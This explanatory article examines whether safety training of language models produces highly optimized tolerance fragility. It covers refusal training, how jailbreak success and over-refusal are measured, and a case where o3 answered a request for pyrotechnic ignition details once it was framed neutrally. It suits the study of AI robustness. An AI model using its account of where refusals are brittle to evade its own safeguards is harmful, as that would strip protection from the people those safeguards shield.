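# Whether safety-trained language models show highly optimized tolerance fragility

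## Safety training, highly optimized tolerance and self-organized criticality

Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) is a theory from physics and control engineering about systems that design or evolution has tuned to withstand particular hazards. According to the theory, this tuning makes a system robust to the hazards its designers expected but fragile to others, and the rare losses can be very large. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, illustrated the idea with a forest full of firebreaks and cited power grids, computer networks and living cells as real cases. Developers also tune large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by training them to refuse harmful requests, testing them against known tricks and patching the weaknesses they find. The models mostly refuse familiar harmful requests but sometimes comply with unfamiliar ones. HOT is one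 possible explanation, but whether the training itself causes this weakness is an open question.

No study yet appears to have explicitly tested a safety-trained language model for highly optimized tolerance (HOT). The evidence comes from experiments run for other reasons, so their measurements need to be distinguished from what they might suggest about HOT.

### From pretraining to refusal

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. For GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model, OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens from web pages, reference works, technical documentation, source code and other material, some of it synthetic. Developers filter this text, but a model with enough knowledge of chemistry to help a student also has some that could help a poisoner.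 A freshly pretrained model continues whatever text it receives and has no tendency to refuse requests.

Safety training is fine-tuning (further training of an already trained network) that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Many researchers call it safety alignment. *Suan* (2026), a paper on one such method, gives the usual order: pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, then optimization to match human preferences.

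In supervised fine-tuning, developers assemble pairs of prompts and good answers, and train the network to imitate those answers by assigning them a high probability, token by token. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that developers teach refusal by mixing ordinary prompts and helpful answers with toxic prompts and safe refusals, so the model learns both behaviors from one dataset. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a single weight sets the balance between harmful and benign examples in the training objective. A higher weight on the harmful examples emphasizes safety but may make the model less useful.

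Preference training uses comparisons between answers instead of single model answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions workers the company engages through outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes less compute, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. In safety training, according to *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), the preferred answer can be a refusal and the rejected one a harmful reply, so each such comparison pushes the model towards declining.

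Reinforcement learning can also start from written rules. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method behind OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. Every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and every category has a written specification of what a safe answer may contain. The model first imitates worked examples that reason about the specification before answering. It then writes its own answers and is rewarded for refusing when it should. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward so that it decreases with the severity of any violation in the answer and, among acceptable answers, increases with helpfulness. The model may therefore offer a general overview where an older one would have refused.

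Developers also train on known attacks. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) lists fine-tuning on adversarial prompts paired with safe answers as a common method, and names GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 as examples. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an ongoing programme in which internal and external testers look for ways around the model's refusals. The company fixes what they find and retests the model on earlier attacks, while automated attackers search for new ones. OpenAI credits new training techniques for part of the model's robustness, but does not say there that it trains on the attacks its testers find.

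Developers base safety training and testing on the kinds of misuse they expect. The anticipated distribution is the range of harmful inputs they trained and tested against, together with how often each kind occurs. An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that safety training did not cover.

A deployed chatbot has further defences around the network. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats refusals learned in post-training, classifiers that screen traffic, and offline abuse detection as separate layers. Anthropic releases a single network under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which differ only in the safeguards around it. One could look for HOT in the whole stack, but the narrower question is what training did to the network itself. An outside filter that blocks an attack makes that harder to see.

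### Refusals, jailbreaks and how researchers count them

Training a model to refuse some requests creates a boundary in the space of possible prompts between those it answers and those it declines. Yuan and colleagues show that this boundary can separate two requests for the same information. They asked o3 twice for the same technical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge. The model answered in full when the request read like a neutral engineering problem, but refused when the request stated its purpose a little more openly.

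A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. The standard measure of a jailbreak is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) divides this measurement into steps. Researchers start with a set of harmful requests. The attack alters each request or the system's settings, and the target model responds. A judge then decides whether each response is harmful. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases, or another language model.

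Researchers cannot simply compare attack success rates across papers. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a new attack succeeds 65% of the time and an older one 40%. Researchers can conclude that the new attack is better only if both figures estimate the same thing. One team may allow a single attempt per request while another makes many and keeps the best. The teams may also have chosen different harmful requests, or used judges with different criteria for harm. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. No serious medical study would do that, but they find that the equivalent is common in work on jailbreaks.

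The warning is important for HOT because the theory concerns differences between expected and unexpected hazards, or between a system before and after someone hardens it. Changing the judge halfway through a study could create or hide such a difference.

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Evaluators therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, especially those that touch on sensitive subjects. Anthropic tests responses to both harmful and benign prompts across the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. Its harmless response rate is the share of harmful prompts on which the response did not facilitate the harm, and its over-refusal rate is the share of benign prompts on which the model declined to engage. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) instead reports a compliance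 rate, the share of benign prompts the model does not refuse, and a safety score, the share of responses that are safe.

A response can refuse a request and still be harmful. Anthropic's evaluators saw responses that declined the explicit request but then gave related operational detail, and they marked many of these as failures. Studies that equate safety with refusal, as Chouldechova and colleagues say most jailbreak studies do, could score the same responses differently.

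### The forest with firebreaks

Carlson and Doyle explain HOT with a toy forest, a square grid in which each cell either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one of the cells. If that cell holds a tree, the fire burns it and every other tree connected to it through an unbroken chain of neighbours; otherwise, nothing burns. The forester wants to maximize the average amount of timber left standing after the spark.

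If the trees grow at random, the damage from a fire depends on how densely they grow. A sparse forest consists of small separate clumps, and a fire burns only one of them. As the forest fills in, the clumps merge, until at a critical density one connected mass stretches across the grid and a single spark can destroy a large part of it. A forester who plans the layout can go well past that density by planting thickly and leaving thin lines of cells empty as firebreaks. Firebreaks take up cells that could hold trees, so she puts them where they prevent the most damage. If most sparks land in one corner, she divides that corner into many small plots and leaves large undivided blocks where sparks are rare.

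Her forest yields far more than a random one, but it has weaknesses that the random one lacks. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire through, and if sparks start landing elsewhere, they land in the big blocks of trees. In a random forest, moving a few trees changes little, and the typical size of a fire does not depend on where the sparks land, because nobody arranged the trees with the sparks in mind.

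The forester has made a robustness trade-off: a gain in robustness to one kind of disturbance that causes a loss of robustness to another. *Complexity and robustness* (2002), a later paper on HOT, uses the phrase "robust yet fragile" and treats the combination as inevitable, where one might have put it down to an accident of evolution or of engineering. Carlson and Doyle name four features of a HOT system:

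1. high performance, with robustness to the uncertainties its designers planned for;
2. hypersensitivity to design flaws and to changes nobody anticipated;
3. a specialized, structured internal arrangement, of a sort that chance would almost never produce;
4. power laws in the sizes of its failures.

In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. For fires, this means large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Carlson and Doyle consider power laws the least important of the four features, because undesigned systems at a critical point also show them.

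Carlson and Doyle also grew a forest one tree at a time, always planting where the expected yield would be highest. This shortsighted procedure produced compact plots and barriers too, without a master plan. Training a neural network also proceeds by many small improvements to an expected score, which is one reason the analogy with language models is tempting. A designer who accepts a lower yield can make the forest somewhat less fragile to flaws in the firebreaks, or to several sparks at once.

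Carlson and Doyle emphasize that their model does not represent any real forest, but it does supply a hypothesis that people in other fields can test, as biologists have tried to do. In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) calculated how sensitive three computer models of cell-division control were to changes in their parts. Researchers doing comparable work on language models would have to identify the hazard, the optimizer and the scarce resource. The scarce resource is much harder to identify in a neural network than in a forest.

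### The sandpile

An older theory also explains how small triggers can cause large failures, but without assuming that anyone designed the system. In *Self-organized criticality*, Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1988) argued that certain extended systems that dissipate energy evolve by themselves into a critical state, in which events have no characteristic size or duration. They called this self-organized criticality (SOC). Creutz's short review of the field, also titled *Self-organized criticality*, gives the sandpile as the prototypical example.

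In the computer version, grains land one at a time on a grid. When the pile at a site becomes too steep, the site topples and passes grains to its neighbours, which may topple in turn. The next grain falls only when this avalanche has ended and every site is stable. Sand can leave the grid only over the edges. *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015) describes the feedback that physicists suspect drives self-organized criticality. A steep pile produces large avalanches, which carry sand over the edge and flatten the pile, while a shallow pile produces small ones, so sand builds up. The pile therefore stays close to one steepness, at which the next grain may move nothing, a few neighbours, or much of the pile.

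"Critical" is used here as in physics, where it describes the point at which certain materials change phase and fluctuations occur on every scale. An experimenter normally reaches that point only by finely adjusting a control such as temperature. The sandpile reaches it without such adjustment, provided that grains arrive slowly, each site has a threshold, and interactions between sites dominate the sandpile's behavior.

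Self-organized criticality (SOC) became so popular that people began to infer it from any power law. Watkins and colleagues call this a logical error because many unrelated processes produce power laws, and they add that an avalanche doesn't prove criticality either. Carlson and Doyle make the same complaint. Their forest model and the sandpile model can produce similar statistics for nearly opposite reasons, since the forest's fires depend on an elaborate arrangement, while the sandpile would behave much the same under many arrangements of its grains.

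### What is in dispute

Researchers agree that safety-trained models fail on some novel inputs, and Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI explicitly call the refusal paradigm brittle. Researchers disagree about whether optimizing against expected misuse causes these failures or only fails to remove them.

If highly optimized tolerance is the right explanation, developers have concentrated a model's defences on the inputs they anticipated and thereby made it weaker elsewhere than it would otherwise be. If self-organized criticality is right, the network sits near a critical point, where a small change in a prompt can set off a cascade that ends in a different answer. Whether developers anticipated the prompt would then matter little. Researchers have looked for signs of criticality in neural networks, but a network could show signs that are unrelated to refusal. The simplest candidate explanation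 is a generalization gap, in which the model does worse on inputs unlike its training data. Such a gap does not necessarily mean that training made the model worse on those inputs.

HOT and a generalization gap are easy to confuse because both leave a model strong on familiar inputs and weak on strange ones. Suppose a forester cuts firebreaks in the north of a forest and none in the south. Fires in the south burn as they would have without her, which is a generalization gap. If she instead has a fixed number of firebreaks and moves the southern ones north, her work in the north makes fires in the south worse than before. HOT requires something like this second case, in which protecting a model on familiar inputs makes it weaker on strange ones.

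Anthropic describes a "helpful-only" version of its model, which has no safeguards. Safety training can hardly make this model comply with more harmful requests, because it does not refuse them to begin with. If there is a HOT effect, it has to appear in a different comparison, such as one between a lightly hardened model and a heavily hardened one, on attacks that the hardening did not target. The explanations are also compatible, since a model might have traded away its robustness to one class of input and never have learned anything about another.

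## How optimizing against expected hazards produces fragility

It is hard to check whether tuning a system for one hazard has weakened it against another. In a power grid or a living cell, nobody can list every part and risk. The model forest has 1,024 cells and one kind of accident, so its designers could quantify the benefits and drawbacks of each choice.

### Planting a 32 by 32 forest

Carlson and Doyle planted their forest on a grid of 32 by 32 cells and scored each layout by its yield, the average share of the grid that still holds trees after one spark has landed. If ρ is the share of cells with trees and ⟨f⟩ is the average share of the grid that burns, the yield is

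Y = ρ − ⟨f⟩

A new tree always adds to ρ, but if it joins two separate clumps, it can add much more to ⟨f⟩. On a full grid, every spark burns every tree, so the yield is zero.

The forester knows how likely a spark is in each cell, say from past fires. If she knew where the next spark would land, she would leave that cell empty and lose nothing. If every cell were equally likely, she would cut the forest into plots of equal size. Carlson and Doyle focused on a case between these extremes, in which the probability of a spark falls with distance from the upper left corner, following the tail of a bell curve. Under their formula, a spark in the lower right corner is roughly 10²⁰ times less likely than one in the upper left.

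They designed the forest in two ways. In one, they cut straight lines of empty cells across a full grid, searching for the best number and position of lines. In the other, they planted one tree at a time without looking ahead. This method examines only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts, yet it reached yields above 0.9.

Both methods crowded the barriers into the upper left. Every empty cell means one fewer tree, but the number of trees a firebreak saves depends on the size of the plot it divides and how often sparks land there. In the upper left, it is worth dividing plots until they are tiny, while in the lower right even a large plot burns too rarely to justify losing trees to a firebreak. Small fires are therefore common and large ones rare, as the forester intended.

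If the sparks instead fall evenly over the whole grid, with the trees in the same layout that scored above 0.9, the chance that a spark hits a given plot equals the plot's share of the area. The biggest plots therefore burn most often. Carlson and Doyle found that the frequency of fires, which used to fall with their size, now rises in proportion to it.

A flaw in a barrier can cause large losses even when sparks land where the forester expected. Suppose a plot of 10 trees catches 10% of all sparks, and a neighbouring plot of 200 trees catches 0.1%. With a gap between them, the two plots together lose an average of 1.2 trees per spark. If one tree grows in the gap, the large plot burns whenever a spark hits the small one, and the average loss rises to about 21 trees. It made sense for the forester to plant such a large plot only because she expected the barrier to hold.

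### A random forest at its critical density

A forest planted at random is a useful comparison because it has no barriers to lose. Manning, Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes* gives its critical density as about 0.59 of the cells. On a very large grid, only fires in the connected mass of trees that spans the grid do noticeable harm. If a cell belongs to this mass with probability P, a spark hits the mass with probability P and then burns a share P of the grid, so the yield at density ρ is ρ − P². Below the critical density, P is zero and nearly every tree survives. Just above it, P rises steeply and the yield falls. A random forest's yield is therefore highest at the critical density, where it is still far below 0.9.

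At that point the sizes of fires follow a power law, as they do in the designed forest, but the two forests have little else in common. The random clusters are fractal, with ragged edges and holes at every scale, whereas the designed plots are compact and have clean borders. Where the sparks fall makes no difference on average over many random forests, but it could matter in a single one, depending on where its largest clump lies.

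The random layout is not especially vulnerable to a change in the sparks, because it had no special protection against the original ones. That does not make it safe. Of the four layouts whose fires Carlson and Doyle compared, it held the fewest trees and still had the largest fires on average.

Random forests show a power law only at the critical density, whereas the tree-by-tree method produced power laws over a range of higher densities and showed nothing unusual as it passed through the critical one. In a longer 1999 paper, Carlson and Doyle also added design to sandpile models and reported the same contrasts with the undesigned versions.

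Because the statistics of failures can look so similar, Carlson and Doyle proposed a different test. A system is probably in a HOT state if its behavior changes radically when it is slightly rearranged, its surroundings change, or its specialized parts are replaced with more random ones. In their laboratory example, water in a straight, smooth pipe can flow without turbulence up to a Reynolds number (a measure of how prone a flow is to turbulence) of about 100,000, while in rough, twisting pipes turbulence sets in below 1,000. The smooth pipe carries far more water for the same pressure, but a little roughness on the wall or some vibration can make its flow turbulent.

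### Dividing a fixed budget

The grid makes the trade-off visible but is awkward to calculate with. Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, removed the map altogether and kept three quantities: the probability pᵢ of each category of hazard, the loss lᵢ when it strikes, and the resource rᵢ that the designer spends on limiting that loss. They called this the probability-loss-resource model. The designer minimizes the expected loss

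J = Σ pᵢlᵢ

while the resources add up to no more than a fixed total.

In the simplest version the total is 1 and the loss is inversely proportional to the resource, lᵢ = 1/rᵢ. (Doyle and Carlson also subtract a constant, so that full protection brings the loss to zero, but this does not affect the best division.) A little more resource for category i lowers the expected loss at the rate pᵢ/rᵢ². If that rate were higher for one category than for another, the designer could gain by moving some resource across. At the optimum, then, pᵢ/rᵢ² has the same value for every category, which makes rᵢ proportional to the square root of pᵢ:

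rᵢ = √pᵢ / Σ√pⱼ

A hazard 100 times rarer than another gets a tenth as much of the resource and does ten times the damage when it occurs. Substituting these shares back into J gives a minimum expected loss of (Σ√pⱼ)².

Take three hazards that make up 90%, 9% and 1% of all events.

| Hazard | Share of events | Share of resource | Loss when it strikes | Loss under an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
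| Common | 90% | 70.3% | 1.42 | 3 |
| Uncommon | 9% | 22.2% | 4.50 | 3 |
| Rare | 1% | 7.4% | 13.49 | 3 |

The tuned design has an expected loss of 1.82, the lowest of any division if the hazard frequencies stay the same. Its expected loss rises to 6.47 if all three hazards become equally common, and to 12.56 if the frequencies are reversed so that the rarest hazard makes up 90% of events. The equal split has an expected loss of 3 in all three cases.

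A smaller change in the frequencies can also erase the tuned design's advantage. If the rare hazard becomes more common and the common one becomes rarer, the two designs perform equally well when the rare hazard's share reaches about 11%. A designer who estimated that share at 1% from a short record could easily be wrong by that much. Doyle and Carlson warn that inaccurate probabilities lead to misplaced resources, "sometimes with disastrous effects", especially for the hazards that received the fewest resources because they seemed least likely.

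They also mention disturbances the designer never listed, such as a new virus or an invasive species, against which the existing resources do not work at all. A heavy loss from one of these does not prove that tuning caused it, because an equal split among three known hazards would also do nothing about a fourth. The fragility specific to tuning appears in the table's rare hazard, whose loss rose from 3 to 13.49 because the designer used that hazard's share of the resource elsewhere.

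This result depends on the total being fixed. Suppose the designer's budget grows to 4.5 units during tuning. She can then favour the common hazard without making any hazard more damaging than before. The rare hazard causes a loss of 3, the same as under the equal split, and the other two cause smaller losses than they did then.

The original lattice forest has a defect that illustrates the same point. On a grid of N by N cells, a firebreak from top to bottom takes up N cells, or 1/N of the forest. Manning and colleagues point out that this fraction approaches zero as the grid grows. On a large enough grid, firebreaks are no longer scarce, and the trade-off disappears because the forester can add so many that she loses almost nothing wherever the sparks land. Real firebreaks cost money to cut and maintain, so later HOT models include an explicit price or limit.

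### How often the largest fires come

The rule that loss equals 1/r applies to a one-dimensional object, such as a long document that an editor cuts into web pages. Twice as many cuts make each page half as long. In a forest, doubling the length of firebreak halves the width of each plot and quarters its area, so the loss falls as 1/r². In general, barriers in a d-dimensional region have d − 1 dimensions, and the loss varies as 1/rᵈ. The best share of resource is then proportional to p^(1/(1 + d)), which is the cube root of p for a forest.

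This relation between probability and loss leads to a power law, which researchers usually express as a cumulative distribution, the frequency of fires of at least a given size. In the probability-loss-resource model, this frequency is inversely proportional to the size raised to the power 1/d. The exponent for a two-dimensional forest is therefore 1/2, so when the minimum size is ten times larger, fires are about 3 times rarer.

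*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) solves a continuous version of the forest model, in which plot size varies smoothly across the forest, and penalizes each unit length of firebreak. It gets a different exponent for the distribution of fire sizes, 1 + 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. For a two-dimensional forest this is 3/2, which makes fires ten times larger about 32 times rarer. Simulations on a 128 by 128 grid agreed with this result. Both models prescribe the same relation between the risk in a place and the size of the plot there, but the continuous model also accounts for how much land has each level of risk when it counts fires.

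Real wildfires have an exponent closer to 1/2. The standard forest-fire model of self-organized criticality has an exponent of about 0.15, which would make fires ten times larger only 1.4 times rarer. Doyle and Carlson compared their curve with 4,284 fires on US Fish and Wildlife Service land between 1986 and 1995 and found a close match. Moritz, Morais and colleagues (2005), in *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance*, found the same agreement in records from Alaska, Australia and the western United States, one of which used tree rings to reach back to 1150. Among some 800 fires they examined in California's Los Padres National Forest, the median fire burned 0.8 square kilometres, but the 15 largest accounted for half of all the land burned in 85 years.

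Manning and colleagues explained why two models of the same theory could give such different results. They studied a third model, in one dimension, with a limited number of sharp cuts. Its exponent was 2 for small events, where cuts are dense, as in the continuous model, and 1 for large events, where cuts are few and far apart, as in the probability-loss-resource model. Fire services record mostly large fires, so their data should resemble the sparse case. But the smaller exponent emerges clearly only when the data contain many closely spaced sizes, which a single optimized system may not produce. Manning and colleagues suggest that real records mix fires from many separately optimized systems, but they left the full analysis for later.

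The match with wildfires is better evidence because the exponent comes from the dimension of the forest, rather than being chosen to fit the data. But researchers have used different dimensions for similar land. Doyle and Carlson matched brush fires in California with d = 1, arguing that rugged terrain breaks up the land, whereas Moritz and colleagues fitted fires in Los Padres, which is also mostly Californian brush, with d = 2 and a limit on the largest fires.

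It is also unclear what does the optimizing. Doyle and Carlson acknowledge that nobody designed the forests in their data as a whole, and that fires from before human intervention have similar exponents. Moritz and colleagues know of no selection process that acts on whole ecosystems, and they concede that "resources" have no clear meaning in a wild forest. Their detailed fire simulator, which included terrain, weather and vegetation but no explicit optimization, reproduced the distribution except for the few largest fires. They suspect that the vegetation has become organized around fire over time. They may be right, but the result also shows that a model can produce the distribution without an optimizer built into it.

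Physicists have not abandoned the rival account either. *The Random Domino Automaton on the Bethe Lattice and Power-Law Cluster-Size Distributions* describes the best-known forest-fire model in that tradition as oversimplified but able to reproduce some meaningful properties of real wildfires. The wildfire data favour HOT's exponent over 0.15, but they are much weaker evidence that HOT's mechanism produced that exponent.

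### Whether the power laws are there from the start

In *Re-inventing Willis*, a history of how scientists keep rediscovering the same sources of power laws, Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that HOT assumes what it is meant to explain. By their count, Carlson and Doyle assume three power laws to derive one. The first two are that the loss from a failure is a power of its size, and so is the amount of resources used to contain it. The third concerns the hazards. Simkin and Roychowdhury see no reason why the risk of fire should fall steadily along a coordinate, as it does in the model, and say the assumption makes sense only if the sites are ranked from most to least dangerous. If risk falls exponentially with rank, the number of sites with risk p is proportional to 1/p, which is a power law.

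Carlson and Doyle chose a bell-curve distribution of sparks to show that the hazards need not follow a power law. Newman and colleagues later proved that in two dimensions this distribution produces an exact power law in fire sizes. Other distributions with exponential tails produce the same law with small logarithmic corrections.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. On a flat surface, the area inside the contour where a bell curve has height p grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so the amount of land at risk level p is proportional to 1/p. The distribution of cells by risk is therefore a power law, even though the distribution of sparks is not. Simkin and Roychowdhury then make a more important concession by showing that any distribution of risks that does not vanish at zero risk gives a power law for the largest failures. This means that two assumptions are enough after all, and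 the hazards can take many forms.

The first of those two assumptions is only that a fire twice as large does twice as much damage. The second, which relates resources to losses, is more substantial, and in a forest it follows from the geometry of areas and perimeters. HOT's power law is therefore not circular, but it depends on that particular relation, and a system without the relation may not have a power law.

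Doyle and Carlson's own example of data compression shows that a system can be fragile without a power law. A good code gives common symbols short code words and rare symbols long ones, because the supply of short code words is limited. The best length for a symbol of probability p is the logarithm of 1/p, which produces no power law. For symbols with frequencies of 90%, 9% and 1%, the ideal code averages 0.52 bits per symbol, against 1.58 for a code that treats them equally. If the frequencies are reversed, the tuned code averages 6.29 bits per symbol. The HOT trade-off can therefore occur without heavy-tailed losses. The reverse is also possible, as in a random forest.

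### Insurance against the largest losses

A forester who maximizes her average yield considers a certain loss of one tree and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a thousand trees equally bad. Newman and colleagues objected that few people would manage a forest this way. A HOT forest occasionally has an enormous fire even if the barriers hold and the sparks land as predicted, because maximizing average yield allows rare, large losses.

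They gave the forester a different goal. If a fire burns a share s of the forest, she values the outcome at

u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α

and maximizes the average of u. With α = 1 she cares only about the average, and the result is the ordinary HOT forest. With a smaller α, each further loss hurts more than the one before, and below zero the loss of the whole forest is infinitely bad. Newman and colleagues named the result "constrained optimization with limited deviations", or COLD.

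This insurance reduced the mean yield only slightly. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells with sparks drawn from a bell curve, the mean yield was 0.904 for the HOT forest, 0.900 with α = −3, and 0.888 with α = −5. Large fires became much rarer. At α = −5, fire sizes follow the HOT power law over only about a fifth of their range, and larger fires are much less frequent than the law predicts. The probability of losing the entire forest falls to zero.

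Newman and colleagues conjectured that a COLD forest would also withstand design flaws and unexpected sparks better. Its largest plots are smaller, so less burns when a barrier leaks or when sparks begin to land in a neglected region. They did not test this, but the three hazards from the earlier table show how it could work. Suppose the designer minimizes the average of the squared loss, which penalizes large losses more heavily. She then allocates resources in proportion to the cube root of each hazard's probability, and the three losses become 1.69, 3.64 and 7.56. The expected loss rises by about 6%, from 1.82 to 1.92. But if the hazards become equally common, her expected loss is 4.29, compared with 6.47 for the fully tuned design, and if their frequencies are reversed, it is 7.15 rather than 12.56. An equal split would still protect better against a reversal. Newman and colleagues note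 that the increase in expected loss could be considerably larger in other models.

Whether a system develops such insurance may depend on the experience that shaped it. *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance* (Zhou, Carlson and Doyle, 2002) describes a simulation in which up to 1,000 small forests, each a grid of 16 by 16 cells, evolved by mutation and selection. Sparks were common in the upper left of the grid and rare in the lower right, and any forest whose yield fell below 0.4 died. For half of the initial population, called tortoises, selection depended on the average yield over all possible sparks. For the other half, called hares, it depended on the result of a single spark in each generation.

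Both kinds developed barriers in the upper left. The tortoises also kept one across the lower right, though this left room for fewer trees. The hares lost theirs because many generations passed without a spark there, and forests that filled the barrier with trees scored slightly better. For long periods the hares took nearly all the available places, and the tortoises survived only because the experiment reserved 50 places for each kind. When a rare spark landed in the lower right, it killed almost every hare. The tortoises then spread into the empty space until the surviving hares multiplied and crowded them out again.

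The hares also had more very large fires than the tortoises' power law would allow. They adapted so quickly to recent sparks that they lost their protection against rare ones, even though nothing in their setup ruled out sparks in the lower right. Zhou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the tortoises with forests that faced selection on single sparks, as the hares did, but mutated more slowly and took longer to build their barriers.

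## What the theory predicts for a safety-trained model

Carlson, Doyle and their colleagues analyzed forests, web pages and compression codes in detail, but nobody appears to have done the same for a language model. As of December 2026, the only text that applies HOT to language models by name seems to be *The Paradox of Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2025), an essay in Maxim Raginsky's newsletter *The Art of the Realizable*. Raginsky writes that developers apply RLHF to chatbots "ad infinitum to force them to operate in a HOT state". He argues that engineering one layer of a complex system to work smoothly exposes or creates weaknesses in the layers connected to it. He gives no measurements and writes more about AI as a technology in society than about refusal.

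No study seems to have tested the "robust yet fragile" idea on safety training under that name either. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026), from a neighbouring field, looks for signs of antifragility, the capacity to benefit from stress, in groups of language-model agents. That is close to the opposite of what HOT predicts. The predictions below are therefore inferences from the theory.

### Matching the parts

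*Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) defines robustness only for a specified system, a property that should persist, the disturbances it should survive, and a measure of how well it does. For refusal, the system is the network without its outside filters. The property is that it withholds harmful help and still answers harmless requests. The disturbances are harmful requests in all the forms people give them, and the usual measure is the attack success rate. Highly optimized tolerance also requires an optimizer and a scarce resource for it to divide.

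The optimizer is training, together with the developers' rounds of testing and patching. Alderson and Doyle use "design" for any process that organizes a system, including trial and error or accident, so this combination counts as design.

Harmful requests correspond fairly well to sparks. They come from outside, some kinds are far more common than others, and developers can estimate the frequencies from past use, as the forester does from past fires. But requests vary in more ways than sparks, which have only two coordinates. They can differ in topic, language, length, tone and disguise, and it is unclear which of these differences matter inside the network. Developers may consider a request new even though the network processes it much like a familiar one.

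Learned refusals are a looser match for firebreaks. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that current alignment training creates only local "safety regions", while harmful knowledge from pretraining survives and stays connected. This resembles a forest with barriers, except that a firebreak lets one plot burn and stops the fire at its edge, whereas a refusal prevents the harmful answer altogether. A refusal is more like an empty cell, where a spark lands and nothing burns. The probability-loss-resource model fits refusals better than the forest model does, because it has no spatial layout and represents only how much protection each kind of hazard gets.

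That protection might consist of training examples, though this is mostly a guess. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) compares a model to a set of springs and derives a rule that further training changes the model's behavior on each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. Refusals learned from a small safety dataset would then weaken sooner than habits learned from a much larger pretraining corpus. The rule resembles HOT's assumption that loss is inversely proportional to resource, and both come from the theory of data compression. But it describes how later training undoes earlier training, not how a fixed model responds to a jailbreak. Developers can also write or generate more examples, so the supply is not really fixed.

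Model capacity is another candidate for the limited resource. A network has a fixed number of parameters, so its capacity is finite, but refusals may use so little of it that they never compete for it.

Tolerated over-refusal is the most convincing of the three. Refusing harmless requests directly sacrifices something the designer wants, as leaving cells empty does for the forester. A model made stricter about chemistry will refuse some students' harmless questions. If the developer limits total over-refusal, the model may have to become more lenient about something else.

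Much depends on that "if". Manning and colleagues describe two ways of limiting resources in HOT models, a fixed cap on the total and a price per unit, and say that the choice has little effect on the distribution of losses. It has a large effect on whether protection against one hazard takes protection away from another. With a price a per unit, the designer minimizes

Σ pᵢ/rᵢ + a Σ rᵢ

and the best amount of protection against each hazard is

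rᵢ = √(pᵢ/a)

which does not depend on the other hazards at all. Suppose requests about chemical weapons become more frequent while everything else arrives as often as before. Under a cap, the developer has to move protection away from other subjects. Under a price, the developer buys more for chemistry and leaves the rest alone. Over-refusal could work either way, depending on whether a company has a firm ceiling for it or weighs it against safety case by case.

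Loss, finally, should be the harm that a jailbreak causes, but researchers have no agreed way to measure it. The attack success rate counts every harmful answer as one failure, which is like counting fires without recording the area burned. Researchers could grade the severity of each answer, or count how many different harmful requests the same trick unlocks, which is perhaps closest to the size of a plot. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) instead measures robustness by the computing effort an attacker needs. Damage in the world matters most, but developers can rarely observe it. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, calls existing evaluation practices inadequate. The choice of measure also matters for the theory, since Manning and colleagues note that if cost does not rise in proportion to size, the power law may appear in the costs and not in the sizes.

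### Where the explanations differ

The table sets out what each explanation would lead one to expect on five tests. The HOT column assumes that some resource is capped.

| Test | HOT | SOC | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated against novel inputs | Few failures on anticipated inputs, many on novel ones | Similar failure rates on both | Few failures on anticipated inputs, more on novel ones |
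| Targeted against random damage inside the network | Slight damage to the refusal mechanism is ruinous; random damage of the same size usually does little | Both kinds of damage have similar, small effects on the overall pattern of failures | No clear prediction |
| Attack transfer between differently trained models | Poor, because each model's weak spots reflect its own hardening | Poor for any particular attack, although the models fail in similar patterns | Good wherever the models' training left out the same things |
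| More hardening, tested on inputs it did not cover | More failures than before | Little lasting change | No change, or fewer failures |
| Sizes of failures | Heavy tail whose shape depends on the defences | Power law with a similar exponent in different models | No particular distribution |

The prediction about damage comes from the layout of the designed forest, where removing a random tree does little harm but planting one in a firebreak can let fire spread between two plots. A random forest has no firebreaks, so it lacks this weakness. But a model could have a compact, easily damaged refusal mechanism without any trade-off. Damage experiments can therefore show that refusal has the specialized structure HOT requires without showing a trade-off.

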